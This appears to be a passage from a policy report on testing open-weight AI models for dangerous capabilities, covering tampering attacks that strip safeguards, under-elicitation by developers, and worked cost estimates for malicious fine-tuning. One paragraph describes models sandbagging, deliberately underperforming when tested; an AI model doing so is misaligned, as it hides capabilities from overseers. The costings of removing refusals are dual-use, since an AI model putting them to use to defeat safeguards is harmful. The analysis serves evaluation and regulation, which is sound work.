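Thinking Machines also fine-tuned "helpful-only" variants of both models, which comply with harmful requests. The company reported that these did no better than existing open-weight models on its weapons and cyber tests, and concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. Besides test scores, it considered whether the models' handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising and running them, might make an existing danger easier to exploit.

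This test is narrower than OpenAI's. Variants altered to comply with requests correspond to the first step of the procedure, and the company doesn't describe further training in biology or hacking. It also doesn't say whether FAR.AI had access to the altered variants or only to the models with their refusals intact. It publishes no scores, so outsiders can't tell how close Inkling came to the comparison models or to any fixed limit.

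The conclusion also concerns only marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available. Thinking Machines argues that people can already download models of comparable or greater strength. That may justify this release, but a regulator couldn't use it, or OpenAI's similar reasoning about gpt-oss, to place a model in a tier defined by harm. The company accepts that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier. It hasn't yet decided what evidence should justify each step towards open weights or how to account for uncertainty.

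### Tampering tests as a guide to untested attacks

Even thorough testers will miss an attack that someone eventually tries. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether the attacks testers run can help predict the success of attacks they haven't run.

One study tested eleven attacks on 65 versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B that had undergone some form of unlearning, which tries to suppress a model's knowledge of a subject after training. The subject was hazardous biology, and the study used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark to measure how much of that knowledge returned under attack. Five of the attacks worked through prompts, and the other six tampered with the model's weights or internal activations.

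Unlearning had cut one version's accuracy from 70 to 26 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from random guessing. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28 percent, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66 percent. An evaluator who relied on prompt attacks would have put this model in the lowest tier.

On 64 of the 65 model versions, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much capability as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then contributed its own attack, which most of the research team had no access to, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Some milder kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmless text, were less powerful, but their success correlated with that of prompt attacks. Adding tampering results to the tests used to predict a model's worst performance under prompts raised the correlation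 between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83.

Tampering with a closed model during evaluation gives a useful safety margin, because its users will only be able to prompt it. Open-weight models don't get this margin, because attackers can tamper with them too. The attacks that Che and colleagues held back were all prompts, so the study didn't test whether today's fine-tuning predicts the results of better fine-tuning next year. A tampering result is therefore still a lower bound on what an open-weight model can do, though a much higher one than prompting gives.

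All the models were also derived from one small model, and the researchers caution that other models may behave differently. They repeated the work on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation.

The best predictions usually drew on several families of attack, which suggests that each family exposes different weaknesses. Testers of open-weight models should therefore try several kinds of tampering and use the highest score.

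### How much testing a model needs

Most developers cannot run an evaluation on the scale of OpenAI's, and most models do not warrant one. Paskov and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND in May 2026, argue that evaluation practices designed mainly for closed models fail to account for the distinct risks of open ones, and they propose "proportional evaluation" instead. Most of the models they reviewed met none of their standards, so the current problem seems to be too little testing.

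One reason to scale testing effort to a model's capability is that extra testing is more useful when it could change a decision. Suppose the threshold is 55 percent, and after testers remove the refusals from two models, one scores 15 percent and the other 48 percent. A million dollars of further training is unlikely to raise the first model's score to the threshold, but it might raise the second's. The money and the scarce specialists should go to the second model.

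Deciding which models need full testing is circular, because nobody knows how capable a model is until someone has tested it. A simple first pass can get around this if it doesn't miss too much. In the gpt-oss study, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, both of which are simpler than building specialist training sets. A first pass that includes both might find most of what a full evaluation would. This evidence comes from one model in one domain, though, so any model that scores within a wide margin of the threshold should go on to fuller testing.

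A model's distance from the hazard threshold would be a steadier guide to how much testing it needs than its distance from the best closed models, which the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses. When closed models improve quickly, open models can fall further behind them while becoming more dangerous, and would then get lighter testing.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) uses "proportionality" in a different sense, taken from EU law. In this sense, a test is proportionate if it provides enough information to justify its burden and no less burdensome test would be equally effective. The paper recommends that researchers record the effectiveness and burden of their tests so that regulators can compare them. Reports like that of Wallace and colleagues help because they show which expensive techniques added little. A later developer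 could then reasonably propose to omit those techniques if it showed that its own model responds the same way.

### Adding a margin to the score

Because a release is permanent, evaluators have to use today's test score to estimate what attackers will get from the model later. They usually cap the computation a model may spend on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap changes the measured capability of AI agents and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. Computing power tends to get cheaper, so an attacker two years from now can afford more computation per task than today's testers. Better software around the model would have a similar effect.

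Suppose a regulator uses a test of 400 cyberattack tasks and sets three tiers. Models that score below 55 percent have no tamper-resistance requirement, those between 55 and 75 percent have a moderate one, and those above 75 percent have a strict one. These numbers are all illustrative, because nobody appears to have established how large the margin should be.

| Stage | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|
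| Model as shipped | 9% | No duty |
| After removing refusals | 37% | No duty |
| After training in the domain, with tools | 48% | No duty |
| Upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval | 52.9% | No duty |
| With an 8-point allowance for later elicitation | 60.9% | Moderate duty |

The altered model solves 192 of the 400 tasks, or 48 percent. The standard error is the square root of 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 400, or about 2.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 43.1 to 52.9 percent. This interval accounts only for chance in which tasks were included in the test.

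The regulator has to estimate the allowance for improvement after release. One way is to use current tools to retest open-weight models published at least a year ago. If three such models had gained 3, 5 and 8 points, the regulator might use the largest gain. It would need to revise the figure regularly and set a separate one for each hazard domain, since a technique that improves an agent's hacking may not improve its performance on biology tasks. For instance, taking the most common answer from many runs didn't improve results in OpenAI's biology tests.

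Adding more tasks wouldn't bring the model in the example under the line. With 1,600 tasks, the interval would shrink to about 2.4 points either side and the total to 58.4 percent. Even with no sampling error, the total would be 56 percent. A developer could fairly object that this adds one cautious assumption to another and that the model may never improve by 8 points. On the test in the example, a model would have to score 42 percent or less to avoid the duty. The margin in effect lowers the line by 13 points, and some harmless models will score within that range.

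As with the loss of safeguards, a regulator should count later improvement only once, either in the threshold or in the margin. A separate, published margin is clearer because anyone who thinks it is too large can dispute it.

A regulator also has to decide how many years the allowance should cover. Eight points might cover a year of progress, but the weights will still be in circulation after ten years, and no reasonable allowance would cover that long. By then, defences will have changed and most attackers will probably be using stronger models. A regulator could set the allowance to cover two or three years, roughly as long as the model is likely to be among the best that people can download.

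## Guarding against developers who test too weakly

In the previous section's example, the allowances raised a model from 48 percent to above the 55 percent threshold. These allowances help only if the testers tried hard. If the developer had stopped after removing the refusals, it would have reported 37 percent, and the same allowances would have raised the model only to about 50 percent. The model would have stayed below the threshold even though every number in the report was true.

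Evaluators call it under-elicitation when a model is tested so weakly that the results understate what it can do. A threshold rule can make under-elicitation profitable for developers.

### What a low score is worth

A developer whose model crosses the threshold may have to filter its data and train again, pay for weeks of tampering tests, or give up the release because no safeguard passes. Avoiding these outcomes could be worth millions of dollars. The temptation to test weakly is greatest when a model is just above the threshold, because small choices in the test set-up can bring the score below it.

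Some developers have an incentive to show that their models are good at hacking, because companies want models that can find flaws in their own software. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI said GLM-5.3 was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and had vetted security partners evaluate it before release. But no tamper-resistance duty depended on those scores, and the company chose to delay the release. Skill with pathogens is also much harder to advertise than skill at finding software flaws.

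### Why tests come out weak

Weak testing often has causes unrelated to thresholds. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports on a review of 445 AI evaluations in a range of fields, which found that papers often left concepts undefined, used weak scoring and claimed more than their evidence supported. Developers also test under time pressure before a launch, and many teams lack the skills to get the best performance out of an AI agent.

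The model itself can also be the cause if it *sandbags*, meaning that it deliberately underperforms because it recognises that it is being tested and that the results have consequences. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists signs of this, including correct reasoning followed by a deliberately wrong answer, and lower scores on capability tests than on real work. In experiments described in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), researchers hid abilities in models and then recovered them with better prompts or by adding random noise to the weights.

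A regulator can rarely prove which of these explanations is right, so it makes sense for the rule to set a minimum standard of testing and consider intent only when setting penalties. Somebody has to test the model again in either case, but a university team that falls short needs help or more time, while a company that discarded its best runs deserves a fine.

### Signs in an evaluation report

| Form of weak testing | How it lowers the score | What a reviewer would see |
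|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Refusals and easily taught skills count as failures | No version trained to comply; a high or missing refusal rate |
| Few attempts | An unreliable ability looks like no ability | One try per task; no number of runs or margin of error |
| Weak tools or a small computing budget | Long tasks stop before the model finishes | No stated limits; many runs that end at the limit |
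| Early checkpoint | Later training adds ability | A version name or date that differs from the released model's |
| Narrow benchmarks | The test misses the dangerous skill or is too easy to separate strong models | One multiple-choice test for a whole domain; identical scores for unequal models |
| Convenient reading of the threshold | A high score doesn't count as crossing | No passing score, or one chosen after the results; no comparison with experts |

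The clearest measurement of how much tools and repeated attempts improve a model's test results comes from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws. In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that partly tested whether models could find and exploit software flaws. Models did badly, and Meta concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. But its testers had given each model an entire source file and asked for a single answer, with no room to show reasoning.

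Glazunov and Brand (2024) reran the tests with a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check on whether an attack had worked. Meta had reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 on the buffer overflow tests, in which the model must feed a program more data than the program has room for. With Meta's original prompt, Glazunov and Brand got 0.02 from one attempt and 0.20 from the best of twenty. With the tools, one attempt scored 0.71 and the best of ten scored a perfect 1.00. On the harder memory corruption tests, the same model's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76, although some problems turned out to have an easy unintended solution. Without that solution, the best score was 0.55.

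Small details also affected scores. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 on the buffer overflow tests with tools and twenty attempts, and 0.72 after the researchers added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

Meta had little to gain from understating a competitor's model, so the most likely explanation is inexperience with agents. Meta's conclusion may have been right, since Glazunov and Brand thought models still needed substantial progress before they could help professional researchers much, but the test couldn't support it. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Meta listed the missing tools and reasoning as a limitation in the next version of the benchmark but kept the same method.

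Several of the other examples come from the forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which acknowledges that they are cherry-picked. On a set of machine-learning research tasks, Anthropic scored its Claude 3.6 Sonnet at 0.21 and the newer 3.7 at 0.24, but METR had already scored the older model at 0.51. Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure. The gap between the two scores for the older model was ten times the improvement from 3.6 to 3.7, so if it came mostly from elicitation, elicitation affected the score far more than the change of model did.

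DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting one attempt per task. When it recalculated with several attempts, the score was about 0.72. The number of attempts matters so much because a model that solves a task 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. Counting the best of ten is fair when the attacker can see which attempt worked, as with a program that crashes, but less fair for a laboratory protocol, where finding out may take weeks of work.

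Computing limits are harder to judge because every test needs one. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that solves 5 percent of tasks when it can use 2 million tokens on each, and might solve 30 percent with 50 million. About 8 percent of AISI's own tasks were solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. At the higher limit, an average run cost around $10 and none cost as much as $60. Five attempts at each of 400 tasks would therefore cost about $20,000, so a large developer that stops at 2 million tokens should explain why. Raising the limit may not improve results in every field. In AISI's later tests, all models stopped improving within the usual computing budget on a set of healthcare questions.

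Few tests run a model inside the kind of system a professional attacker might build. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 was about as good as o3 at capture-the-flag challenges and couldn't complete any of its simulated networks unaided. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, then put the model into its own system. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 79 percent of XBOW's internal benchmark, compared with 55 percent for the company's previous combination of models, and broke into nearly twice as many real targets in the same time. XBOW was advertising its product and didn't rerun OpenAI's tests, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's scores were wrong. OpenAI had also warned that its scores were probably lower bounds. A threshold rule needs an estimate of how far the model's real ability exceeds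 those scores.

The format of a test's questions can hide progress between models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a virology test on which OpenAI reported 59 percent for both o1 and its successor o3, using a version with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which made the test, asked for every correct answer, o1 scored 35 percent and o3 scored 44 percent. The single-answer version was probably too easy to separate the two models. SecureBio published the harder method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI does not appear to have chosen the easier one to mislead readers.

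Developers have the most leeway in setting thresholds. DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six chemistry and biology tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, though the experts had taken the virology test in a harder format. DeepMind still judged the model to be below the level it considers dangerous, because the model didn't consistently help people through the key stages of making a weapon. That may be right, but readers can't check it without knowing what result would have changed DeepMind's mind.

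### How little developers publish

Most developers publish too little for anyone to look for these signs. The SemiAnalysis count found safety results for only 3.6 percent of Chinese models released from 2021 to 15 September 2026, including models whose weights were not published. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that only nine of the 857 models, or 1.1 percent, had results by launch. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capability in cyberattack, biology and loss of control.

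The 3.6 percent figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, explains that the count included 116 research models and didn't extend a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. SemiAnalysis also warned that companies may have run tests privately, and it gave no comparable figure for American companies. On the other hand, a single result on toxicity or privacy was enough for a model to count, even though such tests don't cover weapons.

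Some capable open-weight models have gaps in their public safety documentation. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing body, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Z.AI published no safety framework for the model. Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2, and noted that outsiders could not tell whether the company had skipped the tests or kept them private.

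### Disclosure and what it misses

Reed and colleagues checked three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against a reporting standard called STREAM. None fully described how the testers had elicited the model's abilities, and none stated concretely what result would disprove its conclusion. All three reports missed seven of the 23 items on the researchers' adjusted checklist.

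Under a tamper-resistance rule, the developer should at least disclose which version of the model it tested, how it fine-tuned the model, what tools it provided, and how many attempts and tokens it allowed. It should also set the passing score before testing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting scores at several computing budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability. If the score has leveled off, the model may not have reached its limit, because it may have lacked the tools to use the extra computation.

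Developers who list their testing techniques should also explain why their efforts would match those of real attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks on this point because its framework named fine-tuning and tool use but didn't include that explanation. The security company Irregular set a better example in its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, trying several agent set-ups and reporting the strongest. Disclosure still depends on the developer's honesty about runs it left out, so auditors need the full logs.

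### Comparing the score with general ability

Developers want high scores on general benchmarks because those sell models. A reviewer can use them to estimate what the hazard score ought to be. Item response theory, a statistical method that examiners also use for school tests, gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, b. In its simplest form, the chance of success is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

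According to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), CAISI fitted this kind of statistical model to 35 AI systems and 16 benchmarks to rank DeepSeek V4 Pro. A regulator could use the same method to check a hazard score. If general tests put an AI system's ability at 1.0 and the cyberattack tasks all have a difficulty of 1.4, the system should solve about 40 percent of them. If the developer reports 15 percent, the regulator has good reason to ask for the logs.

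A score below the prediction doesn't prove weak testing, because filtering hazardous data or reducing a model's cyber abilities, as Alibaba and Tencent did, should also lower the score. Developers who did either would need to show that the score stays low after fine-tuning in that domain. The prediction also depends on how well other developers tested their models, and if most of them under-elicited, it will be too low for everyone.

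### Held-back tasks and outside testers

A developer who knows the questions in advance can train a model to get them wrong while keeping most of its ability. Held-back tasks, which developers never see before the test, make this harder. A model that does much better on unseen tasks than on public ones of equal difficulty would look suspicious. For general ability, developers' scores tend to be too high instead, and CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 did better on DeepSeek's own tests than on CAISI's. But someone has to keep writing new held-back tasks, and these tasks reveal nothing extra if the same developer runs them with weak tools.

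Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* criticizes a private company for "grading its own homework". Outside testers deal with that problem if they have enough time and access. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the British and American institutes found K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone directed it and gave it initial access. But the institutes had only the hosted version, so they couldn't fine-tune the weights.

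Independent testers can also test too weakly. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, it reproduced one of the company's published science scores to check that it had set up the model correctly. It then allowed a million tokens per task on its hacking benchmark, compared with AISI's 50 million, though CAISI weights its tokens, so the two counts aren't strictly comparable. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. An auditor who hopes for repeat business from a developer may test less thoroughly.

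### Re-testing after release, and penalties

Outsiders can check a developer's tests much more thoroughly when a model's weights are open. Anyone with enough computing power can remove the model's refusals, train it in a hazard domain and repeat the developer's tests. Outsiders could connect GPT-5 to better tools, but only OpenAI had its weights. AISI already re-tests open-weight models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro level with closed models from four to seven months earlier. A developer who under-tests an open-weight model therefore risks public embarrassment.

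Nobody can recall open weights once they are released, so a re-test after release can only deter the next developer or change how a regulator treats the same company's next model. The regulator could, for example, add a larger margin to that model's score or require outside testing before release.

Re-testers also have to separate weak testing from later progress. If they use methods that nobody had at the time of release, a higher score may only mean that elicitation has improved. To judge the developer, they should use only methods available at release. The regulator should use results from newer methods to estimate the margin for future models.

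Penalties for false statements apply to a developer who invents results or hides its best runs, but not to one who openly reports a single attempt with no tools, so the rule also needs a minimum standard of effort. Fines may also be too small to deter cheating. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, a fine of €15 million, the fixed-sum ceiling in the EU's AI Act, costs a cheating developer €1.5 million on average, which might be less than the cost of complying with the duty. Re-testing makes detection more likely, so penalties and re-testing work better together.

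### Spreading the cost of crossing

The temptation also depends on how abruptly the duty begins. Suppose the full tamper-resistance duty costs a developer $12 million, and a regulator is choosing between three rules:

- A single line imposes the full cost at a score of 55.
- Three steps impose $4 million at 45, $8 million at 55 and $12 million at 65.
- A sliding scale adds $400,000 for each point above 40, up to $12 million at 70.

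The table shows how much four developers would save by testing weakly enough to lose five points.

| True score | Reported score | Saving, single line | Saving, three steps | Saving, sliding scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 43 | $0 | $4 million | $2 million |
| 57 | 52 | $12 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| 67 | 62 | $0 | $4 million | $2 million |
| 80 | 75 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Three steps cut the largest saving from $12 million to $4 million, and a sliding scale cuts it to $2 million, but both give more developers something to gain from weak testing. Whether either is an improvement depends on the expected penalty. If it is $3 million, such as a one-in-ten chance of a $30 million fine, one of the four developers would come out ahead by cheating under the single line, three would under the three steps, and none would under the sliding scale. Each step therefore has to cost less than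 the penalty a cheating developer can expect. A developer on the sliding scale could still save $4 million by scoring ten points lower, but a reviewer would notice a gap that large more easily.

Real duties don't all increase this smoothly. A regulator can raise the attack budget a safeguard must withstand in small steps, but filtering the training data is mostly a single large expense. A ban on release can't be imposed by degrees, and avoiding one may be worth far more than $12 million to a developer. When a model is near the threshold for a ban, the regulator shouldn't rely on the developer's own score. Outside testers should get the weights, with enough time to fine-tune them, before anyone else can download them.

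## Setting the fine-tuning budget for each capability tier

A model above a capability threshold needs a safeguard that survives tampering. No safeguard survives unlimited fine-tuning, so the rule has to state how much fine-tuning the safeguard must withstand. Neither the EU's Code of Practice nor the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI gives an amount.

### What a budget has to specify

Researchers often describe an attack by its number of training steps, but a regulator needs to specify the computation, the data, the number of attempts, the attackers' skill and starting point, the permitted kinds of attack, and the score at which the safeguard counts as broken.

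The computation budget is the number of operations, or hours on a particular chip, that testers may use. The data budget should specify the type of text as well as the amount, since fine-tuning on a thousand public questions and answers is a very different attack from fine-tuning on a thousand pages of private laboratory notes. Casper and colleagues list many studies in which the contents of the fine-tuning data had a large effect on whether an attack worked, but they also say it is unclear whether the need to obtain data would hold attackers back much. It probably wouldn't for removing refusals, because an attacker can prompt the safety-trained model to write the harmful examples itself, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

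The number of attempts matters because fine-tuning has many settings, such as the training algorithm and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. If one combination of settings in fifty breaks a safeguard, ten random attempts would find a working combination 18 percent of the time, 50 attempts 64 percent and 200 attempts 98 percent. A developer's report that one attack failed is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard works.

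Skill covers who carries out the attack, how long they have and what they know. Testers should know exactly how the safeguard works, because developers often publish their methods where attackers can read them. A contractor running public scripts would test the safeguard less rigorously than a researcher who can write a new attack for it.

The starting point is the version of the model that testers fine-tune, along with any other models an attacker could use, for example to write training data or to merge with the target. Developers sometimes publish a base version, which has had little or no safety training, alongside the finished one, and an attacker will choose whichever is easier to alter.

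A budget that permits only fine-tuning leaves out attacks that need less compute. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning also failed against attacks that used no training steps, and that the result depended on how many versions of the attack they tried. Casper and colleagues add that nobody has yet studied methods such as pruning, merging and quantization as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models. The simplest rule is to let testers use any method that fits within the budget.

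The last entry is the score at which the safeguard has failed. Suppose a model scores 70 percent on a hazard test without its safeguard and 30 percent with it, and the danger threshold is 55 percent. An attack then raises the model's score to 52 percent, restoring 22 of the 40 points that the safeguard removed. A researcher who defines failure as recovering half the lost ability would call the safeguard broken, but a regulator who uses the danger threshold would not. The threshold is better for a release rule because it relates to harm. The test should also measure ability, not just compliance.

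### Why training steps mislead

Two attacks that a paper could describe as "10,000 steps" can differ greatly in how much training they involve. Each step updates the model's weights once on a batch of examples, and the attacker chooses the batch size. With one 512-token example per step, 10,000 steps use about 5 million tokens. With sixteen 2,048-token examples per step, they use about 328 million, or 64 times as many.

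The number of training steps also doesn't reflect the size of the model, although a larger model needs more computation per token. Counting tokens accounts for batch size, and counting operations accounts for both batch size and model size. A regulator still needs a price to determine who could afford the attack.

### What one attack costs

The formula for training compute also works for fine-tuning, which takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Consider an attack of 300 million tokens, the length reached in a 2025 test of data filtering on models with about 7 billion parameters. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters:

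6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

An Nvidia H100 chip running at 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak speed, would need 8.6 hours to run the attack. The same attack on a much larger sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, would take 8.8 × 10^19 operations, or about 61 chip-hours, if 49 billion parameters are active at a time.

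The figures here assume a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, though prices vary. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* puts the purchase price of an H100 at roughly $40,000. Spread over four years of constant use, that is $1.14 an hour before electricity, hosting, idle time and profit, so $3 is a plausible rent. At that rate, the attack on the small model costs $26 and the attack on the sparse model costs $184. If the chip reached only 5 percent of its peak speed, which can happen with poorly tuned software, the attack on the small model would cost about $207.

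Memory limits who can run the attack. Ordinary fine-tuning stores about four numbers for each parameter: the weight, the adjustment calculated from the latest batch, and two running averages of past adjustments. At two bytes each, the 6.9-billion-parameter model needs about 55 gigabytes, which fits on one H100 with 80 gigabytes. A sparse model has to keep even its inactive parameters in memory, so one with a trillion parameters in total needs about 8 terabytes, or 100 chips. LoRA, which trains a small add-on while leaving the original weights fixed, needs little more memory than the weights themselves, which take up about 2 terabytes, or 25 chips. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would reduce this to about seven chips, with some loss of quality.

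Attackers also have to pay for failed runs, data and labour. The table assumes that:

- the attacker needs 50 runs to find settings that work;
- setting up the software takes a day, on one chip for the small model and 100 for the sparse one;
- a specialist spends 50 hours collecting and cleaning data;
- an engineer spends 80 hours on the small model and 160 on the sparse one;
- both people cost $100 an hour.

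| Item | 6.9 billion parameters | 49 billion active, 1 trillion in total |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per run | 1.2 × 10^19 | 8.8 × 10^19 |
| Chip-hours per run | 8.6 | 61 |
| Cost of one run | $26 | $184 |
| Cost of 50 runs | $1,300 | $9,200 |
| Chips during set-up | $72 | $7,200 |
| Data | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Engineering | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| Total | $14,400 | $37,400 |

The single successful run accounts for less than half a percent of either total. Labour is the largest item for both models, and a hobbyist who supplies it free and uses public data would pay only about $1,400 to attack the smaller model. Anyone setting a budget in dollars therefore has to specify whether it includes labour. The totals leave out storage, the cost of scoring each altered version, and the loss of speed when many chips work together.

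An attack costs much less once somebody has published a working recipe. Later attackers don't need the 50 runs or the specialist's time, so they pay for little more than one run and the time it takes to start it. Testers who know the safeguard's design should therefore count the cost of discovering an attack only once. If they find one that works, the budget for every later attacker is the cost of repeating it.

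### Matching the budget to the attacker

One way to set the budget is to decide which attackers a tier must stop and estimate what they could spend. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes four types:

- Ordinary users don't change the weights. They rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools for getting round safeguards.
- Skilled developers have one machine, or node, and use public software for fine-tuning and editing models.
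- Professional teams can fine-tune a whole model and build agents and other systems around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a model developer.

The framework doesn't attach amounts of money to these types, but the threat-actor taxonomy divides attackers into five bands by budget: under $1,000, $1,000 to $50,000, $50,000 to $1 million, $1 million to $10 million, and over $10 million. It bases the bands on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million.

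Those totals cover whole operations. A group planning a biological attack with $50,000 is unlikely to spend it all on altering a model, because it would also need equipment, materials and somewhere to work. But a regulator can't assume that a fixed share of the money goes to tampering, because the model may replace the most expensive part of the plan, such as a trained specialist. Using the top of a band as the tampering budget is cautious but defensible.

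The taxonomy puts large-scale malicious fine-tuning in the $1 million to $10 million band, citing the gpt-oss study by Wallace and colleagues. The $26 run in the table above is also fine-tuning. The costs differ mostly because OpenAI's researchers wanted to push the model's abilities as far as they could, while the $26 attack only tries to restore something the safeguard suppressed. A rule that requires "resistance to fine-tuning" could refer to either kind of attack.

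Attackers' technical skill is harder to rank than their money. The taxonomy's second-highest skill level is for people who can change a model's weights, including by abliteration. But the journalist who stripped Llama 3.3 of its safeguards needed only a free tool. Once someone has packaged a method as a tool, it belongs in the budget for ordinary users, however hard it was to invent. AI agents that can write and debug training code may also put fine-tuning in general within ordinary users' reach.

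Attackers can also spend months preparing. The taxonomy draws on a study of American terrorism cases from 1980 to 2016, 272 of which had usable dates. A quarter of the plots took no more than 20 days to plan, but at least another quarter took more than 95. Most of these plots took longer to plan than a one-week test would last. Cyberattackers may work faster. In one of the taxonomy's examples, a criminal group has between a day and a week, and $50,000 to $1 million to spend. At $3 per chip-hour, renting 100 chips for a week would cost $50,400, so the group could afford to attack even a very large model.

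Existing company policies offer little help in setting these budgets. The taxonomy compares how twelve developers describe the attackers they worry about. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker for either weapons or cyberattacks. Others use phrases such as "well-resourced" without defining them. Magic, an American AI company, is the most specific. Its 2024 policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power attacking critical infrastructure. The large open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not published descriptions.

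A tier's budget should reflect who gains most from a model at that level, which is the main reason for it to rise with capability. A model that can explain the basic steps of making a weapon mainly helps novices, who are unlikely to have a professional team. A model that can solve problems specialists can't would help well-funded groups, so its safeguard has to withstand attackers with more money and skill.

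### When a larger budget stops helping

The other way to set the budget is to compare tampering with the attacker's next best source of the same ability. If breaking a safeguard costs $200,000 and training an equivalent model from scratch costs $43,000, an attacker with enough money will train the model. Raising the cost of tampering to $400,000 would protect nobody. The useful budget is therefore the smaller of two amounts:

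budget = min(what the attacker can spend, the cost of the next best source)

The $43,000 figure is about what it would cost to train the smaller model in the table. If its developer used 500 billion tokens, training took about 2.1 × 10^22 operations, or 14,400 chip-hours. If the sparse model's developer used 15.6 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, training would take about 4.6 × 10^24 operations and cost about $9.6 million. These figures cover only the final training run, so they understate what an attacker without the developer's methods and data would spend. They still suggest that much higher tampering budgets can make sense for large models.

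Besides training a model from scratch, an attacker might steal a closed model, pay a specialist or download another open-weight model. Counting the last option could reduce the budget to almost nothing, because anyone can download an unguarded model for free. Every developer would then have the excuse described earlier, that someone else has already released something similar.

A regulator could limit that problem by ignoring other models above the same capability threshold and comparing tampering only with older tools, public documents, hired experts and training from scratch. This would make the budget too strict in some cases, since an attacker could use one of those models instead. But it would stop one careless release from lowering the standard for every later one.

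### An illustrative set of budgets

The tiers in the next table combine the two approaches. They are a worked example based on the assumptions above, not on any law or published framework. The hazard thresholds are scores of 45, 55 and 65 percent on a test of dangerous ability, the same as in the earlier example of spreading the cost of a duty. The budget bands come from the taxonomy. In the first tier, the attacker works unpaid and spends the whole budget on computation. In the other two, half the budget pays for people and data at $100 an hour.

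| | Tier 1: score of 45 to 55 | Tier 2: 55 to 65 | Tier 3: above 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model adds | Useful help with parts of a serious attack | Enough help for someone with basic technical training to cause severe harm | New options for people who are already experts |
| Attackers to stop | Ordinary users and lone skilled developers | Skilled developers and small groups with some money | Professional teams |
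| Total budget | $1,000 | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Share for computation | $1,000 | $25,000 | $500,000 |
| Chip-hours | 330 | 8,300 | 167,000 |
| Runs of 300 million tokens, small model | 38 | 966 | 19,300 |
| Runs of 300 million tokens, sparse model | 5 | 136 | 2,700 |
| People and time | One person, one month | One engineer, six weeks | Ten people, three months |
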